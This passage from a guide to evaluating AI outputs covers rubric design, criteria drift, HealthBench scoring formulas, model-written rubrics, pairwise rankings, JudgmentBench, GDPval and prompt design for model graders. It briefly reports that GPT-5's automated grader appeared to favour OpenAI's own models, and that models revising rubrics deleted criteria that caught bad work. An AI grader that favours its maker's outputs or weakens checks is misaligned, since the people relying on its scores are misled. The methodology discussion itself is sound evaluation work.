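A criterion that causes grading errors needs rewording. A criterion must stay if it is the only one that catches a particular bad output. If a criterion catches no bad outputs, the result is harder to interpret, because the sample may not have contained the flaw it is meant to catch.

Writers can also test their own rubric by looking for bad answers that meet every criterion. Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* method has a model write such answers. In their simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the name. A lawyer could quickly write a contract review that earns all 16 points on the contract rubric while wrongly telling the customer that it owns the software.

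### Criteria drift

Grading also changes what people want from the work, an effect Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift. In their study, nine participants used GPT-3.5 to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for instance, at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns.

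Other participants found that they had never decided what a criterion meant. They all wanted no hashtags, but if a tweet contained #Nike, one wanted "Nike" left out altogether and another wanted it listed without the symbol. Drift also affected the grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants adapted them to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep coming. The study is too small to establish that. Sessions allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool, the task was simple, and the participants worked in software and were not specialists judging work in their own profession. It is still plausible that specialists adapt their criteria in this way, since teachers often revise their rubrics as they mark.

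Drift in the criteria can make the standard clearer, as when someone discovers that "no hashtags" was ambiguous. But changing "all" to "most" because the model kept failing lowers the standard. One way to tell the two kinds of change apart is to ask whether the expert would make the same change for a junior colleague's work.

Drift means that grades given before a revision may no longer match the rubric. Someone has to regrade those outputs, or at least the ones the changed criteria affect, and every published score needs a rubric version attached. Experts could revise indefinitely, so a sensible place to stop is when a fresh batch of outputs leads to no changes.

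### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this process at scale. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an independent version of the benchmark, describes 5,000 health conversations and rubrics written by 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. Zheng and colleagues report 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

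In one sample, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining why people need insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing the fear of needles and 4 for referring dosing questions to her doctor. It deducts 8 for made-up clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. A model grades each criterion separately. The sample reply gets all 6 points for the fear of needles by saying that modern pens have very fine needles and that her healthcare team can teach her to inject. The criterion's wording, "Addresses needle phobia concerns", comes close to rewarding any mention of the fear. A stricter criterion might require the reply to acknowledge that she is frightened.

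About 39% of HealthBench's criteria check completeness and 33% check accuracy. Because so many criteria check completeness, a longer reply has more chances to score, which may be part of why physicians working without AI scored only 0.13 on the benchmark. In Bologna and colleagues' study of answers to patients' questions, physicians wrote shorter answers than the models did. Physicians also scored low on ClinConsensus, where other physicians found that their replies to 285 cases met 34% of the criteria on average. Neither score means that most physicians' answers are bad, because the rubrics seem to list everything a very thorough reply could include, which is more than a doctor would normally write.

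HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026 and covers clinicians' own use of ChatGPT. OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), describes how it was built. A physician holds a conversation with the model, writes a rubric and rates the response from 1 to 7. Each rubric criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Another physician reviews the task's realism, difficulty and rubric, and a final adjudication resolves any remaining ambiguity. At least three physicians see every task. The benchmark contains 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 candidates, and about a third of the 525 are deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

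The selection favoured difficult cases by a factor of about 3.5, so scores are lower than in ordinary use. The physicians also rated difficulty against OpenAI's models, which may affect comparisons with other companies' models.

HealthBench Professional also penalises length. A response loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 (roughly 300 words), so a 4,000-character response loses 5.9 points. The rate seems to have been set to offset the points gained by padding. Raising GPT-5.4's verbosity setting from low to medium added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points before the penalty, and the penalty for that many extra characters is 3.8 points. However, a flat rate is crude because it deducts the same amount from a long clinical document as from an equally long, rambling answer to a quick question. A negative criterion for irrelevant material would distinguish them,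 but graders would have to agree on what is irrelevant.

### How the formula changes the score

Suppose a contract review earns the 8 and the 3 in the invented rubric, misses the renewal clause and triggers the penalty. HealthBench and LiveMedBench divide the net points by the positive points available:

(8 + 3 − 6) / (8 + 5 + 3) = 5/16 = 0.31

A benchmark could instead count an avoided penalty as credit. There would then be 22 points available, and this review would earn only the 8 and the 3:

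(8 + 3) / (8 + 5 + 3 + 6) = 11/22 = 0.50

The same review with the same verdicts thus scores 0.31 or 0.50, depending on the formula. A rubric writer can adopt the second formula without meaning to, by replacing "Tells the customer that it can cancel at any time, −6" with "Does not tell the customer that it can cancel at any time, +6". With that change, even a blank page scores 6/22, or 0.27.

On a single task, the two formulas always rank responses in the same order. If P is the total of the positive points and N the total of the penalties, the second score equals (P × first score + N) / (P + N). This shrinks the differences between responses on tasks with heavy penalties, so the two formulas can rank models differently when scores are averaged over several tasks. For example, a second task might have 10 positive points and no penalties. Model A gets a perfect score on the contract and 5/10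 on the second task, while Model B earns only the 8 on the contract, with no penalty, and 9/10 on the second task. Model A averages higher under the first formula, 0.75 to 0.70, but Model B averages higher under the second, 0.77 to 0.75.

Negative scores cause a similar problem. A review that triggers the penalty and earns nothing scores −6/16, or −0.38. LiveMedBench raises every negative case score to zero before averaging, which hides the difference between a useless answer and a dangerous one. Inspect Evals' version of HealthBench lets single scores go negative and limits only the average. If the bad review is averaged with a perfect one, the result is 0.50 under LiveMedBench's rule and 0.31 under Inspect Evals'.

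ClinConsensus sets a threshold of 10 out of 30 criteria, and responses that meet fewer get no credit. The tenth criterion earns 1/21 and each further one adds another 1/21, so meeting 15 criteria is worth 29% instead of 50%. The 11 models tested scored between 39.6% and 52.1% on the plain average, but between 17.8% and 32.9% with the threshold. Zheng and colleagues chose 10 because the physicians' own replies met roughly that many criteria on average, and they don't present it as a safety standard.

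Scores can differ even when the rubric and formula stay the same. Inspect Evals ran HealthBench with a different model grader, GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.505, compared with a published 0.60, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22, compared with 0.16. On the subset of criteria with the strongest physician agreement, o1's error rate was 20.1%, compared with a published 8%. The o3 and o1 runs covered only 250 conversations, and the tested models may have changed too, so the grader may not explain all of the difference. A published score is comparable only with others that used the same tasks, rubric version, formula, length rule and grader. If a developer publishes the verdict on each criterion, others can recalculate the score with any formula.

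### Whether a model can write the rubric

Writing separate criteria for thousands of tasks is expensive, so many teams have a model do it. Models write good first drafts. Eight of the nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, although they usually removed some and added one or two of their own.

Using model-drafted rubrics unedited is riskier. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers to general requests, choosing hard cases such as those where the worse answer was longer or looked more professional. Seven models picked the human-preferred answer 47% to 60% of the time using their own rubrics and 73% to 85% of the time using human-written ones. Guessing would get 50%. Generating more rubrics or refining them repeatedly hardly helped.

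The model-written rubrics contained only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of their criteria matched nothing on the human list. Some of those extra criteria may have been valid, but others plainly weren't. One request asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric gave credit for asking for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that assumed 3%. The same mistake in a medical rubric would penalise a reply that asks the patient about a missing symptom.

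Later work closed most of this gap. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports a method for generating rubrics that came within 0.3 percentage points of the human ones on the same benchmark. The same model's ordinary rubrics had been 24.1 points behind. Human rubrics stayed ahead on rare, high-stakes distinctions, such as when to refuse or add a safety warning. These are a small part of a general benchmark but may be the main concern in medicine or law.

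The security reports that Asgari and colleagues used are closer to specialised work. Hand-written criteria passed 96% to 98% of correct reports, while model-written criteria passed 2% to 8%, mostly because they required things the task had never asked for, such as advice on fixing the problem. The experiment exaggerates this gap because the author of the hand-written criteria knew which flaws the researchers had planted, and because a report had to meet every criterion to pass. For one model-written rubric, allowing one missed criterion raised the pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4%. A points-based rubric would also penalise correct reports less harshly, but it would still reward advice the task hadn't asked for.

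Asking the model to check its own rubric made the rubric worse. After four rounds of self-review, the hand-written rubric, which had passed 97% of correct reports, passed 6% in one run and 11% in another. Across all the runs, the models deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 had caught a bad report that no other criterion caught, and only 2 had ever wrongly failed a good one. Having a model write its own test reports didn't reveal the problem either, because it wrote the "good" reports to its own standard, so the tests agreed with the rubric almost perfectly.

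In *Rubric Armor*, models repair rubrics without human help, which raised average accuracy on nine sets of answer pairs from 70.1% to 77.1%. This seems to contradict the previous point, but the method looks for bad answers that pass. It accepts a repair if the bad answer then scores lower and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. Neither condition requires good answers to keep passing, and the security rubrics failed by rejecting good answers.

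A few expert verdicts, which take an expert a few hours to produce, helped much more than self-review. Asgari and colleagues showed the model 36 reports marked only pass or fail, and one revision raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to about 83%. The share was 75% on systems from which the model had seen no examples. On a public dataset of summaries and answers that people had checked for unsupported claims, 48 such labels raised the pass rate for sound outputs from 43% to 71%, with almost no drop in the number of bad outputs caught.

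LiveMedBench uses expert knowledge differently, with a small model turning physicians' actual replies into weighted criteria. This bases the rubric on what a doctor wrote, but the rubric also misses anything the doctor left out. Comparing a generated rubric's wording with an expert's is a poor check on any of these methods. In *RubricRAG* (2026), which generated rubrics for HealthBench conversations, the method whose rubrics were closest to the physicians' in wording did less well when a model compared their meaning.

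For specialised work, a model can draft the criteria, but an expert should edit them and label a few dozen outputs to test them on. For later revisions, Asgari and colleagues recommend freezing any criterion that came from a person or from labelled examples. They would let a model delete or merge the others, but not add or tighten any without a test on labelled outputs. When they combined this kind of freeze with the credit-and-blame test, nine of ten rubrics that would otherwise have drifted stayed within five points of where they started.

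## Choosing between scoring one output and comparing two

Rubrics only work if someone can put quality into words. Pairwise comparison doesn't require this, because a lawyer can pick the better of two memos without listing the reasons. But the individual verdicts still have to be combined into an overall result, and knowing that memo B is better than memo A may not help a buyer who wants to know whether memo B is safe to rely on.

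### From verdicts to a ranking

Counting wins is fair only if every competitor faces the same opponents equally often. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for the strength of the opposition. It gives each competitor a positive number s, its strength, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

In an invented example, lawyers compare contract reviews from three AI systems, with 30 comparisons for each pair. System A beats B 20 times to 10, B beats C 20 times to 10, and A beats C 24 times to 6. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, because A should then beat B in 4/(4 + 2) of their comparisons, B should beat C in 2/(2 + 1), and A should beat C in 4/(4 + 1). Real results rarely fit exactly, so software looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Scale AI's *How we compute the Elo-scale Rankings*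 counts a tie as half a win for each side.

The lawyers could have skipped the comparisons between A and C. The other two pairs are enough to give the same strengths, which predict that A would beat C 80% of the time. Skipping pairs saves a lot of work when there are many systems to rank.

Papers often use θ, the natural logarithm of strength, which turns the formula into e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B). Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a scale where doubling the strength adds about 120 points. Elo also has settings that Bradley-Terry lacks, and its rankings can depend heavily on how users choose them, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025).

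Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would predict the same results as 4, 2 and 1, so the model can't show whether any of the three systems is good. It also reduces quality to one number. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by 20 to 10, all three would get equal strengths despite the lawyers' clear preferences. The basic model treats every judge as equally reliable. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn that this can bias a leaderboard, and that more data can then increase confidence in a wrong ranking. Their version estimates each judge's reliability from the same comparisons, without an answer key.

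### JudgmentBench

Testing which format orders outputs better requires knowing the right order without using either format to find it. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built the order into the outputs. The researchers took 30 tasks from a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey, such as finding the provisions of a services agreement that a change of control would trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs for each task at three levels. The prompt set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance, all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". The researchers generated 50 versions of each output so that the results would not depend on a single one.

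The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated formats from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
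| How often the higher-level output won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when a method puts the three levels in the intended order, 0.5 when it swaps two adjacent levels and −1 when it reverses the order. Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task before calculating the correlation. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons and averaged the rubric scores. The pooled comparisons put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 29 of the 30 tasks, while the pooled rubric scores did so on 17, close to the 15 expected by chance.

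Verdicts that were right only two-thirds of the time could produce a nearly perfect order because they were pooled. Each pair of levels was compared about 17 times on each task. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helps less with rubric scores, because if a rubric's criteria favour the wrong level on some task, adding graders won't correct the error. So the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 is relevant to a benchmark with many graders, but for a firm that asks one lawyer for one verdict, the relevant gap is between 66.9% and 54.2%.

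The time saving also depends on the number of outputs. The study had three outputs per task, which make three pairs, so both formats needed three judgments. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, and at the median times comparing them all would take 86 minutes, against 47 minutes for scoring each one. If every pair is compared, the two formats take about the same time at six outputs. Each lawyer in the study also saw each of a task's outputs twice over three consecutive comparisons, so comparing two unfamiliar memos would probably take longer than 1.9 minutes.

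Yang and colleagues repeated the test with eight model graders, and all eight recovered the intended order better by comparing two outputs than by scoring one at a time. These are the shares of judgments in which the higher-level output won, for the lawyers and five of the models.

| Grader | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
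| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Four of the five models did worse than chance with the rubrics. GPT-5.4 did so because of its deductions. The points it awarded rose with the intended quality level, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its deductions rose from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. This left net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the "excellent" outputs scored lowest. When the researchers ignored the deductions, the share of tasks on which "excellent" outscored "intermediate" rose from 37% to 83%. Ignoring deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores. GPT-5.4 may have deducted points unfairly, but if the "excellent" outputs did contain more errors or irrelevant material, the intended order was wrong.

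### How far the result holds

In 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, the higher-level output was the longer one. A grader that always picked the longer output would have beaten every lawyer and every model in the study, so Claude Opus 4.8's score of 89% is weak evidence of legal judgment.

To measure the effect of length, the researchers kept the "excellent" output from 300 of the original comparisons and generated a longer version of the other output. If the other output had been 400 words shorter than the "excellent" one, the new version was about 400 words longer than it. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged the new pairs. They had preferred the "excellent" output 70.3% of the time, but now did so only 43.7% of the time.

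Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part due to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q:

before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%. This assumes that the new version differed from the old one only in length, which is doubtful because a longer memo may contain more useful analysis. In that case, some of L is real quality.

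With the effect of length removed, the "excellent" output would win 57% of comparisons, not far above the 54.2% achieved with rubrics. But rubric scores can also rise with length, as on HealthBench, so length may have raised the 54.2% too. The study reports no rubric scores for the lengthened outputs, so it is unclear how much of the lead over rubrics would remain if the outputs were equally long.

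The results by experience also cast some doubt on the intended order. Lawyers with up to three years in practice chose the higher-level output 75% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. If the order reflected real quality, the most experienced lawyers should have chosen the higher-level output at least as often. These groups contained only three and seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance.

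The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be deep but imprecise. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4, but not lawyers, judge 1,500 pairs with mixed qualities. Comparing two outputs kept a similar lead over scoring each one alone, 58% to 45%.

Experts wrote the rubrics, but in other respects this was not a fair test of them. When the researchers compared two levels on a single criterion, both outputs earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. In the rest, the better output was only slightly more likely to score higher. For example, "excellent" outputs scored higher than "intermediate" ones in 14.1% of comparisons and lower in 10.5%. This would be expected if the rubrics mainly checked whether a memo included certain content, and Claude included it at every level. An analysis of five of the rubrics supports this explanation, since most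 of their items concerned completeness. The rubrics might have done much better if their writers had tested them on good and bad outputs and revised them until the good ones scored higher.

It is also unclear whether two lawyers would choose the same memo. Each output had so many versions that different lawyers judged an identical pair only three times. When two lawyers compared the same levels on the same task, usually in different versions, they agreed 55.3% of the time. Two judges who chose independently, each picking the higher level 66.9% of the time, would agree about as often (0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7%). So the lawyers tended to prefer the higher level, but there was little sign that they agreed any further about particular tasks.

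JudgmentBench shows that many quick comparisons can reveal a preference that an untested rubric misses, although much of that preference may be for length. It gives little reason to think that rubrics in general can't rank legal work.

### Verdicts that people can check

Grades are sometimes audited as well as used to rank outputs. In *SoK*, an October 2026 review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl accepts that comparison is the strongest challenge to rubrics when the goal is a ranking, but argues that rubrics should be the default for law exams and other assessments that someone may need to audit. An auditor must be able to check the standard, how the grader applied it to each answer, and the final decision. A rubric sets out the standard in advance, and each verdict concerns one stated point.

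Suppose a junior lawyer's contract review loses eight points for failing to state the liability cap. The lawyer can point to the paragraph that states it, and a second grader can check it in a minute. If the grader had only said that another review was better, the lawyer would have nothing specific to dispute or improve. The same work could also win or lose depending on which reviews it was compared with, which is hard to defend if the result decides whether someone passes. In some settings the law also requires reasons for the decision.

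Nagl objects to JudgmentBench's prompted quality levels and untested rubrics, both mentioned above. He adds that real answers differ in which issues they address, and that rubrics are good at detecting this. His point is plausible, since the three levels in JudgmentBench came from one model working from the same documents, but confirming it would require a study of naturally varying work.

A verdict that can be checked can still be wrong. In a Polish study that Nagl cites, a model grader was given an exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them between 8 and 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. A quotation from the answer shows that the words are there, but not that they meet the criterion. Nagl acknowledges that no method in the review can yet be trusted to grade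 exams alone, and that his own work on rubric-based graders may bias his reading.

He also argues more against preferences given without reasons than against comparison itself. Graders can write down why they preferred one output, but their reasons may cover different points each time. With a rubric, every grader has to address the same points.

### GDPval's professionals and its automated grader

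OpenAI chose comparison for GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and financial analysis (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). For each of the 220 public tasks, professionals from the relevant occupation saw the request, its reference files and unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by human professionals. They judged whether each model's output was better than, as good as or worse than the human's, and explained why. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

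Using a professional's work as the opponent partly solves the problem that Bradley-Terry strengths are only relative. A model that wins half its comparisons is about as good as the people it competed with, as judged by the graders. However, the headline figure depends on how ties are counted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, notes that the leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate for wins plus ties.

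The researchers removed model names from filenames but did not change the outputs' style or content, so graders could sometimes still guess which model had written an output. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The comparisons averaged over an hour each, far longer than those in JudgmentBench. Three graders judged each of three outputs per task, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each and the study's minimum rate of $40 an hour, these would cost about $79,000 per model.

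OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5 as a cheaper option. Its agreement with the professionals was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between professionals. The later version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues reports the same figures and adds that the grader also sees a rubric, which experts wrote and reviewed.

The five-point gap is larger than it looks because a grader that called every comparison a tie would still score at least 50%. The formula counts a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. The automated grader scores 15.7 points above 50%, and the professionals score 20.8 points above it.

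Agreement was also highest on the weakest models. Their work usually loses and is easier to tell from a professional's, and raw agreement tends to be high when one verdict dominates. The automated grader agreed less well with professionals about the more capable OpenAI models, which suggests self-preference, a bias that can be stronger when comparing two outputs than when scoring one. The figures also leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader could not handle them reliably, for example when they needed internet access. OpenAI says in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that the grader is not yet as reliable as experts and that it does not use the grader to replace them.

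Other organisations now use the tasks to rank models against each other. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the top three models have Elo ratings of 1866, 1857 and 1856, each with a margin of about ±26 points. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the order of the three means very little. Ratings are set relative to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is fixed at 1600. The top model's rating implies that it would beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 82% of the time, but not that a professional would accept its work.

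### Which format to use

Comparison is the better choice when the decision is between options, such as which of two models to buy or whether a new prompt improves on the old one. It is most useful when experts recognise good work more easily than they can describe it, and when there are only a few options or enough graders to pool their verdicts. The outputs should be of similar length. If they aren't, the organisers can reverse the length difference in a sample of pairs, as Yang and colleagues did, and check whether the preference holds.

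Scoring is better for deciding whether an output is good enough to use. A comparison of two contract reviews produces a winner even if both wrongly tell the customer that it can cancel at any time. Scoring is also better when someone has to correct the work or contest the grade, or when results from different months must be comparable. Before relying on a rubric's total score, though, it is worth checking that the rubric gives higher scores to outputs that experts consider better.

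Many projects need both formats, and the simplest way to combine them is to score first and compare afterwards. A firm choosing between AI systems could reject any contract review that contains false advice or misses the liability cap, then have lawyers compare the ones that remain. This keeps a well-written but dangerous review from winning. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a benchmark of office work that combines the two formats in a single rating, using a rubric to grade success and comparisons to judge analysis and presentation.

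Graders can also use a rubric while comparing outputs, as GDPval's automated grader does. This makes them more likely to consider the same points, but there is little evidence that it improves accuracy. On four US law-school exams that Nagl discusses, GPT-5 did no better when it used the professor's rubric to compare answers than when it used the rubric to score each answer.

A firm that needs a pass mark can still use comparison by judging each output against fixed reference outputs. Its partners might choose one contract review they consider barely acceptable, and a new review would have to beat it to pass. Graders could give a reason under each criterion, so the review's author could contest the result. Nagl points out that nobody has tested this combination. He also suggests a smaller change to ordinary scoring, reserving up to a tenth of the points for overall judgment and awarding them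 only with a written reason.

Comparisons can also improve a rubric. If lawyers keep preferring one review over another with the same score, their reason can become a new criterion. If their only reason is that the preferred review seemed more thorough, it is worth checking whether that review was just longer. At JudgmentBench's median speed, 50 comparisons would take a lawyer a little over an hour and a half, plus the time to explain the surprising ones.

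## How to build a model grader

Building a model grader means deciding what the model reads, what it must return, which model to use and how many times to call it. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from graders that check one output at a time against written criteria.

### The parts of a grading call

A grading call is a single request to a model. It usually contains the task, the source documents, the output to be graded, one or more criteria, and instructions for reaching a verdict. This invented prompt is for the contract review from earlier examples.

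> **Task:** Review this software contract for the customer and explain the main risks.
>
> **Contract:** [full text]
>
> **Review to grade:** [full text]
>
> **Instructions:** Decide whether the review meets the criterion below. Accept any wording with the same meaning. Give no credit if the review raises the topic but gets it wrong. First copy the sentence from the review that best supports your verdict, or write "none". Then give your reason in one sentence. Then answer MET, NOT MET or CANNOT ASSESS. Use CANNOT ASSESS only if you lack something you need to judge the criterion, not if the review leaves the point out.
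>
> **Criterion:** States that the supplier's liability for lost data is capped at one month's fees.

The grader might return this:

> **Quotation:** "If the supplier loses your data, it will owe you no more than a year's fees."
>
> **Reason:** The review identifies the cap but gives the wrong amount.
>
> **Verdict:** NOT MET

The second and third sentences of the instructions target two common errors. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that strong models sometimes accept partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, and sometimes demand things the criterion never required. Stricter wording doesn't reliably help. In checking long logs of AI coding work, a stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Anyone who changes the model should therefore test the wording again.

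The quotation lets a person check the verdict in seconds, and software can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the review. The quotation comes before the verdict because a model writes its answer in order, and a verdict written first couldn't draw on it. The written reason is weaker evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe open-source grading software that requires a reason for every verdict, but they warn that models' explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations.

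The prompt also needs a default for when the grader finds no evidence. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), the grader flags a fault only if it finds specific evidence. Requiring evidence also works well for criteria that earn points, because it guards against false credit. But if a criterion deducts points for dangerous advice, the same rule means the output loses no points when the grader is unsure.

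A "cannot assess" verdict keeps the grader from guessing, but the grader's designer has to decide how it affects the score. Suppose a review earns the 8 points for the liability cap and the 5 for the renewal clause, but says that its replacement wording, worth 3, is in an attachment the grader never received. Skipping that criterion gives 13/13, or 1.00, while counting it as zero gives 13/16, or 0.81. Autorubric offers both options, as well as partial credit and outright failure. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems build business software, skips a criterion if the grader's reply is unreadable. This avoids penalising the output for the grader's failure, but a grader that fails often could inflate scores, so the number of skipped criteria is worth reporting.

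Not every call needs all these parts. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, gave the grader only the report and one criterion. It left out the task because the criteria were self-contained and the task might have confused the grader. For a criterion such as "Makes no false statement about the contract", the grader would also need the contract.

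### Five methods compared

Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, tested whether more elaborate graders are more accurate. They compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** one call with the instructions, the whole rubric and the output.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric, adding a role for the grader, decision rules and examples.
- **List of items:** a separate call gives a yes-or-no verdict on each item in the rubric, and software adds them up.
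- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and software finds weights for them.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for the instructions and examples that give the smallest error on practice data.

Experts had already graded all four datasets: 235 school essays, 48 answers about biology techniques, 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA online, and 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests. The table shows GPT-4.1's normalised error, the average gap between its score and the experts' as a fraction of the scale. Dev and colleagues did not run every method on every dataset.

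| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| List of items | – | 0.144 | 0.086 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | – | – | 0.235 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

Across the five models tested, the single rubric had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Many of the differences were within the margin of error.

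The study's headline result, that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, shows the benefit of using a better model, because the weaker models in the comparison also used the single-rubric prompt. Those models were GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA orders (9 points) and Prometheus, an older model fine-tuned for grading, on the harmful requests (21 to 25 points). The evidence for the method itself comes from comparisons like those in the table.

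Tuning may still be useful despite the poor results for prompt optimisation. Prompt optimisation and criteria decomposition both relied on synthetic practice examples, which one model wrote and another checked, and Dev and colleagues suspect that the graders overfitted to them. By contrast, a rubric in the security study by Asgari and colleagues improved greatly when it was tuned on 36 reports with expert verdicts. Some of the optimised prompts may also have been broken. On the DNA orders, four of the five models had the same error, 0.188, which could happen if each gave nearly every attempt the same score.

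A non-expert took five hours to grade 47 essays, which cost $300 at $60 an hour. GPT-4.1 graded them in 10 seconds for $0.19. Even at crowdworker rates of about $16 an hour, a person would cost roughly 400 times as much as the model. These figures exclude the cost of the expert grades needed to test the model grader.

GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the non-experts' on the essays. It was also 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, but that difference was not significant. Only three people graded each dataset, and those who graded biology had taken no more than introductory college courses in it, so matching them is weak evidence that a model can replace a biologist. The models are also old now, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

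These results don't necessarily conflict with the criterion-by-criterion grading used in benchmarks such as HealthBench and ProfBench. In RAND's decomposition, a model invented the criteria, and the weighted sum of their scores had to match an overall score that experts had given without them. On ProfBench, experts wrote the criteria and judged each one, so the grader has to match those individual verdicts. RAND's biology dataset is a closer parallel, since each question came with an expert's list of items. There, grading item by item helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1's rose from 0.120 to 0.144.

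### One criterion per call or the whole rubric

A rubric can have separate criteria without needing a separate call for each. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared grading one criterion per call with grading the whole rubric in one call. Three inexpensive recent models graded 1,021 short outputs from nine datasets both ways, giving about 5,000 verdicts per model. Accuracy was about the same in 16 of the 27 comparisons, and 7 were inconclusive. Grading the whole rubric at once was about 6 points more accurate for two models on essays by language learners, and about 5 points less accurate in the other two comparisons.

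Grading the whole rubric at once took about a fifth as many calls, but it cut costs by only about 45% for two models and 19% for the third. Most of the cost was for text the models wrote, including their reasoning, and they had to reason about every criterion either way.

The order of the prompt also affects the cost, because providers often charge less for the start of a prompt if it repeats the start of an earlier one. Rao and Callison-Burch's software put the criterion before the output, so the output's text was billed at full price in almost every call. The contract prompt puts the criterion last, so calls for the other criteria would begin with the same text and could get the discount.

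Long outputs are a stronger reason to separate the criteria. Peng and colleagues tested graders on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and on coding logs averaging 49,400. Putting four or five criteria in one call made little difference on the reports, but on the logs it lowered every model's score, often by more than 10 points, probably because the evidence for each criterion was scattered across a long text. A contract review of a few pages is more like the reports, while a grader that has to read a whole case file probably needs one criterion per call.

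Separate calls also reduce the halo effect, which matters most for broad qualities such as "clarity" and less for specific criteria such as whether the review states a particular sum.

### With or without a reference answer

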